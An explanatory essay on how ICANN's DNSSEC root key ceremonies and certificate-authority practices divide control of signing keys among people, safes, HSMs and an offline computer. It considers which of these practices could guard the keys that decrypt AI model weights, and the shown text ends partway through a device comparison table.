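# Key ceremonies for the DNSSEC root and certificate authorities as a model for guarding AI weight-decryption keys

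## What a key ceremony is and what it protects

A key ceremony is a scripted session in which several people together bring a cryptographic key into use, in front of witnesses, and then lock it away again. A cryptographic key is a long secret number that a computer uses to sign or unlock data. Some keys are so important that their owners use ceremonies to keep any one person from using them alone or unobserved. Duane Wessels of Verisign, the company that maintains the topmost file of the internet's naming system, explains in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* that the word "ceremony" refers only to the formality of the proceedings.

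The best-known ceremonies protect the key at the top of DNSSEC, a set of extensions that lets computers check the answers they get from the Domain Name System (DNS). ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has run them since 2010, usually four times a year. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, hold ceremonies for their own most important keys, and the rules for the DNSSEC key are partly based on theirs. *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) adapts a statement that Verisign wrote for its certificate business.

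AI developers hold a different kind of key, which decrypts the weights of their models and may deserve similar care. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Whether a ceremony suits such a key depends on what the key does and how often someone needs it.

### Keys, signatures and the devices that hold them

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of mathematically related keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-chosen private key from its public key.

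The owner of such a pair can sign a document by feeding it and her private key into a calculation. This produces a signature, a short string that anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if a forger alters one character of the document or signs it with another key. Signing leaves the document readable to everyone, and DNSSEC relies on signatures alone. BIND 9's *DNSSEC Guide*, part of the documentation for a widely used DNS server program, points out that DNSSEC does not encrypt or hide anything.

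Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can recover, or decrypt, its contents. Engineers normally encrypt large files with a single secret key that also decrypts them.

Signing and decryption put very different demands on whoever guards the key. Computers can check a signature without the private key, so the owner can sign on Monday, return the key to a safe, and let millions of computers check the signature for weeks. Decryption requires the secret key whenever somebody wants to read the file. A thief with a signing key can forge documents until the people who rely on that key stop accepting it, but a thief with a decryption key and a copy of the encrypted file can read the file, and changing the key later won't undo that. Losing the only copy of a signing key is disruptive, sometimes severely, while losing the only copy of a decryption key makes the encrypted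 data permanently unreadable.

Owners of valuable keys commonly keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs or decrypts data internally and outputs only the result. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone forces the case open. An HSM therefore makes a key very hard to copy, but it protects much less against misuse, because once its operators have activated it, it will sign false records as well as true ones. Much of a ceremony consists of controlling who activates the HSM and checking what goes into it. Wessels describes how ICANN keeps the HSMs for the DNSSEC key in locked safes inside locked rooms and takes them out for the ceremony.

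### One lookup, from the root to icann.org

The DNS turns names such as www.icann.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It is a hierarchy of zones, with the root zone at the top, top-level domains such as org below it, and the domains that organisations register, such as icann.org, below those. A resolver is a computer, often at an internet provider, that looks up names for users. The original DNS gave resolvers no reliable way to tell a true answer from a forged one, so an attacker who got a resolver to accept a false address could send users to a machine the attacker controlled.

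DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers. The root zone, like most signed zones, has two key pairs. The key-signing key (KSK) signs only the zone's own set of keys, and the zone-signing key (ZSK) signs the rest of the zone's records. ICANN operates the root's KSK, and Verisign operates the root's ZSK. A resolver that has to find www.icann.org and has nothing cached from earlier lookups makes the following checks.

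1. The resolver already holds a copy of the public half of the root KSK. This stored copy is its trust anchor. The resolver's operator installed it, or it came with the software.
2. The resolver fetches the root's set of public keys, which includes both the KSK and the ZSK, together with a signature over the set. It checks the signature with the stored KSK. If the check succeeds, it can rely on the root's ZSK as well. Cloudflare's *How does DNSSEC work?* describes the same step for zones in general.
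3. The resolver queries a root server about org. The reply gives the names of org's servers and a hash of org's own KSK, a hash being a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Verisign has signed that hash with the root's ZSK, and the resolver checks the signature.
4. The resolver fetches org's key set from org's servers, computes the hash of the KSK in it, and compares the result with the hash from the root. If they match, it uses org's KSK to check org's ZSK.
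5. Org's servers supply a signed hash of icann.org's KSK. The resolver repeats the comparison one level down and finally checks the address of www.icann.org with icann.org's ZSK.

If a check fails, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. ICANN's explainer for general readers, *DNSSEC*, follows the same path from the root through org to icann.org, but simplifies it so that each parent zone signs its child's key directly. Ljunggren and colleagues describe the actual arrangement, in which the parent signs a hash of the child's key.

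In this sequence, the private half of the root KSK is used only for the signature in step 2, which ICANN made at a ceremony weeks or months earlier. The rest of the chain depends on that signature. The root has no parent to sign its key, so resolvers must store the public half in advance. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, a briefing for network operators, ICANN staff member Arends (2026) calls the root KSK the single trust anchor for the whole system. Someone who stole the private half, and who could also get between a resolver and the real servers, could forge a valid-looking answer for any name on the internet.

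### The matching chain for a website

A browser opening a secure connection performs a similar series of checks, independent of DNSSEC. It relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority signs a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

When a browser connects to www.example.org, the site sends its own certificate and that of an intermediate certificate authority. The browser checks the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate's public key, then checks the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the public key of a root certificate authority, taken from a list that came with the browser or operating system. Lastly, the site signs fresh data to prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The root list corresponds to the resolver's trust anchor, and the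 intermediate's key is used for routine signing, as the ZSK is in the DNS.

A stolen key's value to an attacker differs between the two systems because resolvers depend on a single root KSK for the whole DNS, whereas browsers trust roots from many organisations. Most of those roots can vouch for any site, so an attacker who wants a false certificate can target the weakest one.

### Why the top key stays offline

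Both systems keep the top key disconnected from any network and use a lesser key for routine signing, because the top key is so hard to replace. A new root KSK is useless until the operators of validating resolvers everywhere have it, and ICANN does not run those resolvers. *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from IANA, the ICANN-run function that manages the root zone, shows how slow a replacement, or rollover, is. The original key signed from July 2010 until October 2018, and its successor signed until 11 October 2026, when the current key, KSK-2024, took over. ICANN generated KSK-2024 in April 2024, published it in the root zone in January 2025, and plans to remove the old key in March 2027, almost three years after the work began. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry, ICANN reported on 15 October that the rollover had gone to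 plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems.

Verisign, by contrast, replaces the root's ZSK every three months, and resolver operators don't have to do anything. Resolvers accept the new ZSK because the KSK has signed it. Certificate authorities can likewise replace an intermediate without changing browsers' root lists. If an intermediate's key leaks, the authority can revoke its certificate, bring the root key out of storage and sign a replacement. Replacing a root, however, means getting a new entry into every browser and device, including old ones that no longer receive updates.

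Both designs thus expose the key that is easy to replace, though its theft is still a risk. A thief who stole the root's ZSK could forge root records until the KSK's signatures over that ZSK expired. In a 2022 signing schedule that CircleID reproduces, each of these signatures lasted about three weeks.

Every use of an offline key takes people, travel and time. This is practical for the DNS root because the KSK signs only when the set of keys changes, so one session produces all the signatures for the next quarter.

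### The first root ceremonies, in 2010

ICANN, Verisign and the US Department of Commerce brought DNSSEC to the root cautiously. IANA's *Launch Status Updates* (2009), a series of notices that continued into later years, records the steps. ICANN and Verisign began signing the root zone internally in December 2009. Between January and May 2010, the thirteen root servers switched in stages to a signed zone with deliberately unusable keys, so that engineers could see whether the larger replies broke anything before anyone depended on the signatures. The engineers found no harmful effects, but ICANN and Verisign still moved the launch from 1 July to 15 July to allow more analysis and testing.

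The first ceremony took place on 16 June 2010 in Culpeper, Virginia. According to the slides in ICANN's *DNSSEC for the Root Zone*, 30 people spent seven hours in a small room without laptops. Sixteen were outside volunteers from the technical community, and eleven were ICANN staff and contractors. The group generated the root KSK and used it to sign Verisign's working keys for the coming quarter. ICANN approved the new key for use only after a copy was in secure storage at its other site, in El Segundo, California. The second ceremony took place in El Segundo on 12 July, and the signed root zone went live three days later.

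On the day of the first ceremony, ICANN (2010) announced that three cameras had filmed all of it and that the recordings would support an outside audit. The aim was to build widespread confidence among internet engineers, who would have to rely on a key that almost none of them had seen made. ICANN also claimed that its processes were thought to be more open and better engineered for security than those of many commercial certificate authorities. This was its assessment of its own work, but it promised to publish the design documents so that others could check the design and borrow from it. The ceremonies have continued since, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the sixty-second in August 2026.

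### Quorums and shares

A ceremony needs to involve several people without depending on any one of them. The usual tool is a quorum, a rule that any *m* of *n* holders must act together. Suppose three company directors, Ana, Ben and Chidi, each hold a card for a vault that opens with any two of the three cards. Ana cannot open it alone, so the vault stays secure if one director is dishonest or careless. If Ben falls ill, Ana and Chidi can still get in. Requiring all three cards would protect better against theft, but losing one card would lock everyone out.

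An HSM can enforce such a rule by keeping the whole key inside the device and refusing to activate until enough holders have inserted their cards. Secret sharing instead divides the key itself into shares. Suppose the secret is the number 5. Someone draws a straight line on squared paper that starts at height 5 on the left-hand edge and rises two squares for every square to the right. Ana's share is the line's height one square along, which is 7. Ben's is the height at two squares, 9, and Chidi's is the height at three, 11. Any two of them can draw a line through their points and follow it back to the edge, where they read off 5. Ana alone can't find the secret, because a line through her one point could start at any height. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no information about the secret.

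Simply cutting a password into pieces would be worse, because each holder would know part of it and have less to guess.

The DNSSEC root divides control among people in two ways. Under the plan set out before the first session in *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), seven outside volunteers at each site hold the keys to deposit boxes containing HSM credentials. Seven more people each keep a share of the key that encrypts the root KSK's backups. Sharing protects that key only until the holders reassemble it, so they do this inside an HSM, following a script, with others watching.

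### Keys that decrypt a model's weights

An AI developer can protect a weights file with two layers of encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key, which stays inside an HSM or a similar service, encrypts the data key. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts it and sends it back. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights into memory. Besides adding protection, the second layer is convenient. The HSM only has to handle a key a few dozen bytes long, even if the weights file is enormous, and the developer can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting the data key, without re-encrypting the weights.

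This resembles the DNS root, where a closely held key sits above a working key, but the wrapping key is needed every time a server loads the weights without already holding the data key. A developer that starts servers around the clock cannot lock the wrapping key in a safe until the next quarter, as ICANN does with the KSK. The data key also leaves the HSM by design, and the decrypted weights stay in the server's memory for as long as the model runs. A thief who copies the weights from memory needs neither key, and one who gets the data key and the encrypted file can still decrypt the model even if the developer changes its keys immediately afterwards. An AI developer that wants to borrow from ICANN and the certificate authorities therefore has to work out which of their practices still help when the key is used for decryption and machines need it all day.

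## Dividing access among people

At each of ICANN's key management facilities, in El Segundo and Culpeper, several groups of people hold different keys, safe combinations and credentials, so that no one person can reach an HSM and activate it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the roles and the number of people each needs. The Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority, a committee drawn from ICANN and its affiliate PTI, now maintains the practice statement that Ljunggren and colleagues first wrote. Under the eighth edition, of April 2025, nobody may hold more than one of these roles.

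### What each role can open

The ceremony administrator is a trained staff member who runs the session and carries out most of the steps in the script. She keeps the guard key, which works in every deposit box at the site, but each box also needs the personal key of its crypto officer to open. She can walk through the outer parts of the building alone, but needs an internal witness to enter the ceremony room or the safe room behind it. If something unplanned happens during a session, she consults the witness and then decides what to do.

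The internal witness, also a trained staff member, follows the script alongside the ceremony administrator, records any departure from it and attests that the group carried out the script. The witness can't enter the safe room without a ceremony administrator either.

The system administrator looks after the doors, cameras, computers and cooling, and is the only one with the codes for programming the access control and alarm systems. The administrator may enter the ceremony room with a witness, but may enter the safe room only as an escorted visitor.

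One group of safe security controllers opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs, and another opens the credentials safe, which contains the deposit boxes. Two people know each combination, so a ceremony can go ahead if one of them is ill. Controllers need an escort everywhere in the building, and nobody may serve on both safes or at both sites.

Each crypto officer takes home the personal key to one deposit box, but the credentials it protects stay in the box, in a sealed, numbered bag. A burglar who stole the key would still have to get through the doors, open the safe and obtain the guard key. Each site has seven officers, fourteen in all, and any three of a site's seven can activate its HSMs.

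Seven recovery key share holders serve both sites and take no part in routine signings. Each keeps one share of the key that protects the backups in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must show ICANN once a year that they still have their share. Any five shares can rebuild the key.

| Role | People required | What one person can do alone | What takes several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site, who may serve both | Enter the outer areas; keep the guard key | Enter the ceremony room and safe room, with an internal witness |
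| Internal witness | At least 2 per site, who may serve both | Enter the outer areas | Enter the ceremony room with either kind of administrator, and the safe room with a ceremony administrator |
| System administrator | At least 2 per site, who may serve both | Enter the outer areas; keep the access and alarm codes | Enter the ceremony room, with an internal witness |
| Safe security controller | 2 per safe, so 4 per site and 8 in all | Keep a safe combination | Open that safe, after a ceremony administrator and a witness have let the controller in |
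| Crypto officer | 7 per site, 14 in all | Keep the key to one deposit box | Open the box with the guard key; activate an HSM with two other officers |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 for both sites | Keep one share | Rebuild the backup-protecting key with four other holders |

Filling every role at both sites takes at least 35 people, or 41 at the staffing level that IANA prefers.

### Outsiders with keys

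IANA calls the crypto officers and share holders trusted community representatives. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign may become one. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* gives two reasons for bringing in outsiders. Spreading control among many people guards against unauthorised access, and respected engineers can report to the wider technical community on how ICANN manages the key.

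The crypto officers are the only people outside the staff who have to open something in a signing session. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, last revised in 2018, marks only the officers, the auditor and Verisign's representative as non-staff. A manager who pressured her own employees could get the room and both safes open, but she has no authority over the officers. Verisign's people cannot serve as officers, which keeps the root's two keys under separate control. The policy authority applies the same separation to everyone, so nobody who shares control of the KSK may share control of the ZSK.

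Candidates send ICANN a statement of interest, and ICANN considers them when a place opens. It named the first representatives on the day of the first ceremony. ICANN's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) describes that list as provisional, in case travel problems meant calling on the backups. People in trusted roles, including the representatives, must prove their identity in person and pass a background check covering employment, references, education and, where national law allows, finances. ICANN repeats the check at least every five years.

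IANA lists the 21 current holders under 17 countries. The seven officers at each site come from seven different countries, so a government that pressured its own nationals would get only one of the three officers needed for a quorum. The largest national group among the share holders is two people from the United States, and five share holders are needed. But both facilities are in the United States, and officers have to travel there to use their keys, so this spread offers less protection against the American authorities.

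The practice statement provides for limited terms, but four of the 21 have served since 2010. Most of the others are newer, because ICANN replaced all seven officers at Culpeper and four of the seven at El Segundo between 2022 and 2025. Another twelve people serve as backups. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports that ICANN appointed eight new representatives in November 2025.

Handovers can take place during ordinary sessions. The agendas in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* list one new officer in October 2024 and two in February 2025. The retiring officer and the successor open the box with the ceremony administrator and check its contents. The administrator then arranges for a new lock or assigns a vacant box, and gives the successor two new keys to test. When a safe controller leaves, a remaining or new controller sets a new combination.

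When a share holder leaves, she hands over her sealed bag, and the ceremony administrator, the witness and the new holder inspect it. The share does not change, so its secrecy depends on the seal having stayed intact the whole time she had the bag.

All of these outsiders are volunteers. ICANN pays for their flights and accommodation and gives them a stipend for incidental costs, but IANA notes in its 2022 procedure that they are "not contractually bound to fulfill their duties". An officer who thinks something improper is happening can refuse to insert her card without breaching a contract. She can also fail to turn up. ICANN allows for absences by appointing seven officers at each site, where three are enough, and it aims to have at least four at each ceremony. A site would lose its quorum only if five of its seven officers dropped out, and the other site would still have its own seven.

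### Counting the people in the room

Opening every lock for a routine signing takes seven people. The practice statement lists one ceremony administrator, one internal witness, one controller for each of the two safes, and three crypto officers. The 2020 edition gave the same total.

IANA's 2022 procedure requires nine people, adding a second internal witness and a system administrator to those seven. At least two authorised people must be in the ceremony room whenever it is occupied, and the additional two can stay there with the guests while the ceremony administrator and the first witness are in the safe room. IANA has since revised the procedure, and the index in its *Policies and Procedures* lists a version that took effect in March 2024.

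The usual attendance is larger still. *Key Ceremony Roles* gives a minimum of thirteen people, including a second ceremony administrator, a member of the team that plans the ceremonies, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. A fourth crypto officer brings the total to fourteen. In a post published by LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a serving officer wrote that four officers took part in the April 2025 ceremony at Culpeper, and that it was the first in his two years with no exceptions to the script. ICANN hopes its volunteers will make public reports like this one. His remark about exceptions also suggests that small departures from the script are common.

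Nobody has to corrupt the extra people to open a lock. They make a conspiracy harder because they are in the room, watching.

### The odds of a conspiracy

According to the policy authority, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group that could collude in any of the required combinations should be less than one in a million. The authority doesn't show its calculation, but readers can roughly check the figure from the staffing numbers.

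A site with the minimum staff has two ceremony administrators, two internal witnesses, two controllers of the equipment safe and two controllers of the credentials safe. If each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that a given pair includes at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that all four pairs do is 0.0975⁴, about 9 in 100,000. The conspirators also need at least three dishonest crypto officers out of seven, which has a probability of about 0.0038. The chance of both is roughly one in three million.

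So the claim holds for that site, but only narrowly. IANA would prefer four ceremony administrators and four internal witnesses in total, and they may serve at both sites. If all of them can work at the site in question, the chance that a given one of those two roles includes a dishonest person rises to about 18.5%, and the overall figure rises to about 1.2 in a million. Extra staff make it easier to hold a ceremony when someone is ill, but they also give a conspirator more people to recruit.

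Stealing the key through its backups is harder. The thieves would need a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, a controller of the equipment safe and five of the seven share holders. On the same assumptions, the chance of finding such a group is about one in 180 million. For the Domain Key, which protects backups on the newer HSMs, the 2025 edition of the practice statement lets "Recovery Key Share Holders or Crypto Officers" supply the five. The two outside groups are therefore less separate than before, but the thieves would still need five outsiders.

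The weak point here is the assumption that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. Colleagues share managers, friends and a payroll, and an employer or a blackmailer could put pressure on several of them at once. If a site's staff all acted together, only the crypto officers could stop them, and the chance that three of the seven were dishonest is about one in 270. This is a strong argument for including outsiders, but it also means that the arrangement's security depends heavily on whether staff can get access without them.

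### A published PIN and a drill

In some emergencies, staff can activate an HSM without the officers. Each officer's card has a PIN, but it is not secret, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to "11223344" for every smartcard. Anyone with three officers' cards and an HSM that accepts them can therefore activate the device. The safeguards are the box, safe and room that hold each card, and a rule that enough officers for a quorum must stay present while the HSM is active.

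IANA doesn't explain the choice in that policy, but a practical benefit is that the PIN isn't lost if an officer forgets it or dies.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers cases where officers cannot reach a working site. Staff must first tell the officers that a ceremony is needed, then postpone it if there is time before the current signatures expire. The officers may be able to send their keys by courier, an arrangement ICANN used in 2020. If they cannot, staff film the event, write attestations and drill the deposit boxes open. Staff can then sign the next set of keys, and hold an extraordinary ceremony with new box keys once enough officers can attend.

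ICANN has good reasons to allow a ceremony without the officers. If the signatures over the root's keys expired, resolvers that check DNSSEC would start rejecting answers for the whole DNS, which ICANN clearly regards as worse. But the officers only receive notice and cannot veto the decision. Under the practice statement, ICANN may depart from its normal controls in a disaster without any outsider's agreement, provided the operator's own management consents and somebody documents the change.

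The rules are also less strict in practice than they first appear. Under the 2020 practice statement, which was current when IANA issued its 2022 procedure, the policy authority required three officers to be present whenever anyone opened a deposit box. But the headcount table in the 2022 procedure calls for only two officers at a handover, and one when staff force open a box whose key is missing. The three-officer rule may apply only to signing sessions, though its wording covers any opening.

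Officers also depend on staff to set up their locks. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness program each new lock and test both of the officer's future keys in it, and no officer has to attend. Someone who copied a key at that stage could later open the box without drilling it. The main physical evidence would then be the sealed bag inside, provided that the officer checked its number and condition the next time she opened the box.

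The smallest group that could get at the key depends on how much damage its members are prepared to do.

| Way of reaching the key | Smallest group | Outsiders needed | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the proper keys and combinations | 7: ceremony administrator, internal witness, one controller per safe, three crypto officers | 3 | Opened bags |
| Drill three deposit boxes | 4: ceremony administrator, internal witness, one controller per safe | 0 | Opened bags and ruined locks |
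| Force both safes and three boxes | 2: ceremony administrator, internal witness | 0 | All of the above and two damaged safes |
| Rebuild the key from a backup | 8: ceremony administrator, internal witness, one equipment safe controller, five share holders | 5 | Opened backup and share bags |

These are the minimum numbers under the access rules. Entry logs and video cameras would record any of the four attempts, and a pair with power tools would need a long time undisturbed. The group of four is the most troubling, because all four are staff and ICANN has documented their method for emergencies. On the 5% assumption, the chance of finding four such people at a site with minimum staffing is about one in 11,000. The one-in-a-million figure is for the normal combinations only.

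Crypto officers can therefore prevent misuse in an ordinary session, since the HSM will not activate without three of their cards. They also have to notice misuse, because a dishonest ceremony administrator might persuade three honest officers to activate the HSM and then feed it a false request, which only the checks made during signing would stop. Against staff who are willing to break the boxes, the officers' locks mainly provide evidence of the break-in. Each site normally hosts about two ceremonies a year, so if nobody acted on the logs or the video, an officer might not find her ruined lock for six months.

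Evidence of a break-in is still useful after a signing key is stolen, because ICANN can replace a stolen KSK and aims to be able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours. An AI developer that found the broken locks after its weights were stolen could do little. It could give each outside holder a secret PIN beforehand, so that drilling the locks would not be enough to get the key, but it might then lose the key for good if too many holders forgot their PINs or died.

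## Preparing the room, the safes and the offline equipment

The building around those locks determines how much time a thief would have to work on them. IANA divides each key management facility into seven tiers, from the outer doors to the HSMs and deposit boxes. Nobody can reach a tier without passing the one before it, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires each tier to be harder to force than the last.

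### From the front desk to the safe room

A third party manages the building that houses each facility, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025). A crypto officer who arrives for a session shows government identification and signs in, and reception staff check her bags if they can. After that she needs an escort.

| Tier | Area | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
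| 1–3 | Everything between the street and the ceremony room | Ceremony administrators, system administrators and internal witnesses, alone |
| 4 | Ceremony room | An internal witness together with either kind of administrator |
| 5 | Safe room, a cage that opens only into the ceremony room | A ceremony administrator together with an internal witness |
| 6 | The two safes | The controller of each safe, with an escort |
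| 7 | The HSMs in one safe and the deposit boxes in the other | Crypto officers, with an escort |

ICANN's own access system controls tiers 3 to 6 and logs each entry. To enter, an authorised person needs at least two proofs of identity, including a token that is hard to copy.

The rule for entering the ceremony room and the safe room also applies to staying in them. If the internal witness steps out of the safe room, the ceremony administrator has to leave too. This prevents a lone insider from hiding a camera or tampering with a safe between sessions. Two insiders working together could still do so, but the rules about visits make that harder.

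The access control managers are PTI's president or a delegate and anyone else the policy authority appoints. A manager tells an alarm-monitoring company about each planned visit. The company must treat any unannounced entry as an intrusion, even if the visitors used valid cards, and IANA also treats a loss of contact between the company and the alarm system as an intrusion. This makes a break-in by a few staff members harder, because they would have to persuade a manager to announce their visit, perhaps by inventing a repair, or finish before anyone came.

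They would also struggle to give an accomplice a card. The system administrator needs a ceremony administrator and a witness to escort her into the safe room, where the access system's controls are. IANA forbids those two to hold her programming codes. When somebody leaves, ICANN destroys their card, but its entry can stay in the system until people in all three roles are next at the site for another reason.

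The building's manager is a weaker point. The doors stay locked if the power fails, so each also has a mechanical lock for emergencies, and the manager keeps a key. Using the key always sets off an alarm. The monitoring company then notifies ICANN's staff but relies on the manager's guards to investigate. The same firm may also run the cameras. A corrupt guard would still have to get into two locked safes, but he would be well placed to explain away the alarm.

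IANA recommends keeping the video from between sessions for at least six months. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) date two El Segundo sessions to 11 February and 12 August, six months and a day apart. If an officer found a damaged lock at the second session, a site that kept video for only six months would already be deleting footage that investigators needed.

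Other rules deal with accidents and eavesdropping. The HSMs go in the upper compartment of their safe in case of a flood, and the safes and bags together must keep out water from the sprinklers. Rooms where people use or store the key must be at least 10 metres from any unmonitored public area. IANA lists this distance under electromagnetic radiation, so it is presumably meant to stop someone outside from picking up stray signals from the equipment.

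### Why there are two safes

The equipment safe contains the HSMs and the encrypted backups of the root KSK, and the credentials safe contains the crypto officers' cards. Since the cards' PIN is public, a thief with an HSM and three cards could sign with the key.

The HSMs and the cards that activate them are in separate safes, and different people know the combinations. A thief who bribes one controller, or finds a note with her combination on it, gets either HSMs that won't activate or locked boxes of cards without the HSMs. With a single safe, one leaked combination would expose both the HSMs and the boxes.

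Having two safes also lets staff do routine work with the contents of one while the other stays locked. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, depositing a backup or repairing an HSM requires only a controller of the equipment safe, while replacing a crypto officer requires only controllers of the credentials safe.

This arrangement protects against people who misuse a combination, but it does little to stop a gang with power tools. Both safes stand in the same cage, so a gang with enough time to force one could probably force the other.

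### Sealed bags and matching numbers

Before anyone leaves a session, staff put the equipment and the officers' credentials in tamper-evident bags, which are signed and sealed before going back into the safes. Each bag has a serial number, which is recorded in a log, and a seal that shows whether the bag has been opened.

The number on a bag matters as much as the seal, because a thief who cuts the bag open could put the contents in a new one, but the new bag's number would not match the log. To hide the switch, he would have to forge a bag with the same number and signatures, or alter the log. Some bags may also be easier to defeat than their makers claim, and IANA tells staff to consider replacing a share holder's bag if it has visible wear or "known vulnerabilities". The bags reveal tampering only if somebody checks them carefully before opening them.

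ICANN also checks the numbers in an acceptance test each time a new HSM is delivered, because someone could have swapped the device for an altered one on its way from the factory.

1. The maker ships the HSM in a numbered tamper-evident bag and sends the bag's number and the device's serial number to ICANN by a separate route.
2. In the ceremony room, staff inspect the bag and compare both numbers with the maker's message.
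3. If everything matches, they seal the HSM in another bag, log the new number, and lock the device in the safe room or the equipment safe.
4. Before anyone loads a key into the HSM at a later ceremony, staff check the bag and the serial number again, this time against their own log.

The check is useful only because the numbers travel separately from the HSM. Anyone who swapped the device could also swap a sheet packed with it, but with separate routes an attacker has to interfere with both the parcel and the message. The numbers will still match if someone at the factory altered the device before sealing the bag, or if the maker's design has a flaw.

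An acceptance test needs at least one ceremony administrator, one internal witness, one controller of the equipment safe and one system administrator. All work for ICANN or PTI, so outsiders have to rely on the records. For its sixtieth ceremony, IANA published the annotated script of a separate HSM acceptance test, with recordings from three cameras.

### A computer that never goes online

People give instructions to the HSM through an ordinary computer. Malicious software on that computer couldn't extract the private key, but it could make the HSM sign an attacker's key and hide the signature among the files that leave the room.

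ICANN keeps the signing computer off every network, so an attacker on the internet can't reach it while the HSM is active. The computer communicates with the HSM over a direct cable, and Verisign's requests and the finished signatures travel on portable media. Those media are the remaining route for an attack, because a malformed request file could exploit a bug in the software that reads it.

The computer also starts from read-only media rather than from installed software. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes the system, the Ceremony Operating Environment (COEN), which combines a customised version of Debian Linux with ICANN's signing tools and software libraries from HSM makers. Malware that got in during one session could not write itself to the media and be there for the next.

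ICANN publishes the whole image as a file, along with a hash that changes if any part of the file changes. The image for the sixtieth ceremony was about 614 megabytes, and its hash was 64 characters long. A standard word list can turn such a hash into 32 ordinary words, which are easier to read aloud. One release's hash began with 2363d9, which becomes "blowtorch Galveston sugar".

In the room, the ceremony administrator computes the hash of the media and everyone compares it with the published hash. If the two match, the media hold exactly the published software. A dishonest employee can't swap in an altered copy on the morning of the session unless the comparison goes wrong. Anyone can later download the file and study what ran.

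The check has four limits.

- **The published software may itself be bad.** The hash would match just as well if the image contained a back door. ICANN designed COEN so that anyone can rebuild it from the public source code and get the same hash, which connects the image to code that reviewers can read. But the image also includes compiled libraries from the HSM makers, and rebuilding it does not show what those do.
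- **The computer may be compromised underneath.** Firmware, the software built into a computer's circuit boards, runs before the operating system loads, and the hash doesn't cover it. Here ICANN depends on the safe and the sealed bag.
- **The hash may come from the software under suspicion.** If the signing computer has already started from the media, a malicious image could simply display the expected hash. Computing it on a separate, trusted computer avoids this problem.
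- **Someone may have replaced the published hash.** An attacker who took over the website could change both the file and the hash. People with older copies, or who rebuild the image themselves, would notice.

Rebuilding the image requires full administrator rights, and on some Linux systems the hash will match only if the user first turns off a security feature. Few people probably go to this effort, but one careful person who gets a different result and reports it is enough to alert others.

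The licence for these tools lets anyone reuse them free of charge, so an AI developer could adapt ICANN's offline system for its own ceremonies instead of building one from scratch. It would still have to write and review the parts that handle decryption keys.

### What the HSM has to withstand

The US government's standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140, has four security levels. IANA's 2025 key management policy allows an HSM validated at level 4 of the older edition, FIPS 140-2, or one validated or under review at level 3 of the newer edition, FIPS 140-3.

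In practice, the two levels differ in how the device responds when a thief attacks its case. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), level 4 of the older edition requires an envelope around the device that detects tampering and responds to it. Level 3 of the newer edition requires a hard opaque coating or enclosure, protection against probes pushed in through openings, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door. ICANN considers active tamper monitoring the main feature missing from the newer level 3. A device with active monitoring detects an attack on its case even when it is switched off, and wipes itself.

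This protection relies on active monitoring, which needs constant power, and a failed battery can disable the device. ICANN keeps its HSMs in a safe for most of the year, so it looked for a model that could retain its keys for a long time without external power.

ICANN considered adding controls to make up for the lower level but decided against it, reasoning that if thieves reached the HSMs, its response would be the same at either level. That is fair as far as ICANN's response goes, but the level also affects what thieves can do. They could take a device without active monitoring to a laboratory and work on it for weeks, whereas one with monitoring might already have erased the key. ICANN can accept this risk because it can replace a signing key. An AI developer can't undo the theft of a decryption key, so it has more reason to pay for the higher level.

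ICANN's documents differ slightly on the rule. The 2025 version of the practice statement that Ljunggren and colleagues first wrote accepts level 3 or higher under either edition of the standard, so a level 3 device validated under the older edition would satisfy the practice statement but not the policy. Both documents also allow devices still awaiting validation. In 2024 ICANN generated the new root key on such a device, assuming the certificate would arrive before the key came into use.

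Validation applies to a design and does not prove that the delivered unit is genuine or unaltered, so ICANN also needs the acceptance test.

### From Keyper to Luna

For its first fourteen years the root KSK was kept in HSMs of the Keyper family, which ICANN chose because no other viable device then had an overall level 4 validation. In April 2023 ICANN learned that the maker would stop producing them, so it needed a replacement and a new key to go with it. ICANN tested two candidates in detail, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 and a device from Utimaco. Both were suitable, but the Luna had a built-in screen and could back up its keys to a dedicated second HSM. Witnesses can check that screen instead of relying only on the signing computer's display, which malicious software could falsify.

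| | Keyper PLUS | Thales Luna USB HSM 7 |
|---|---|---|
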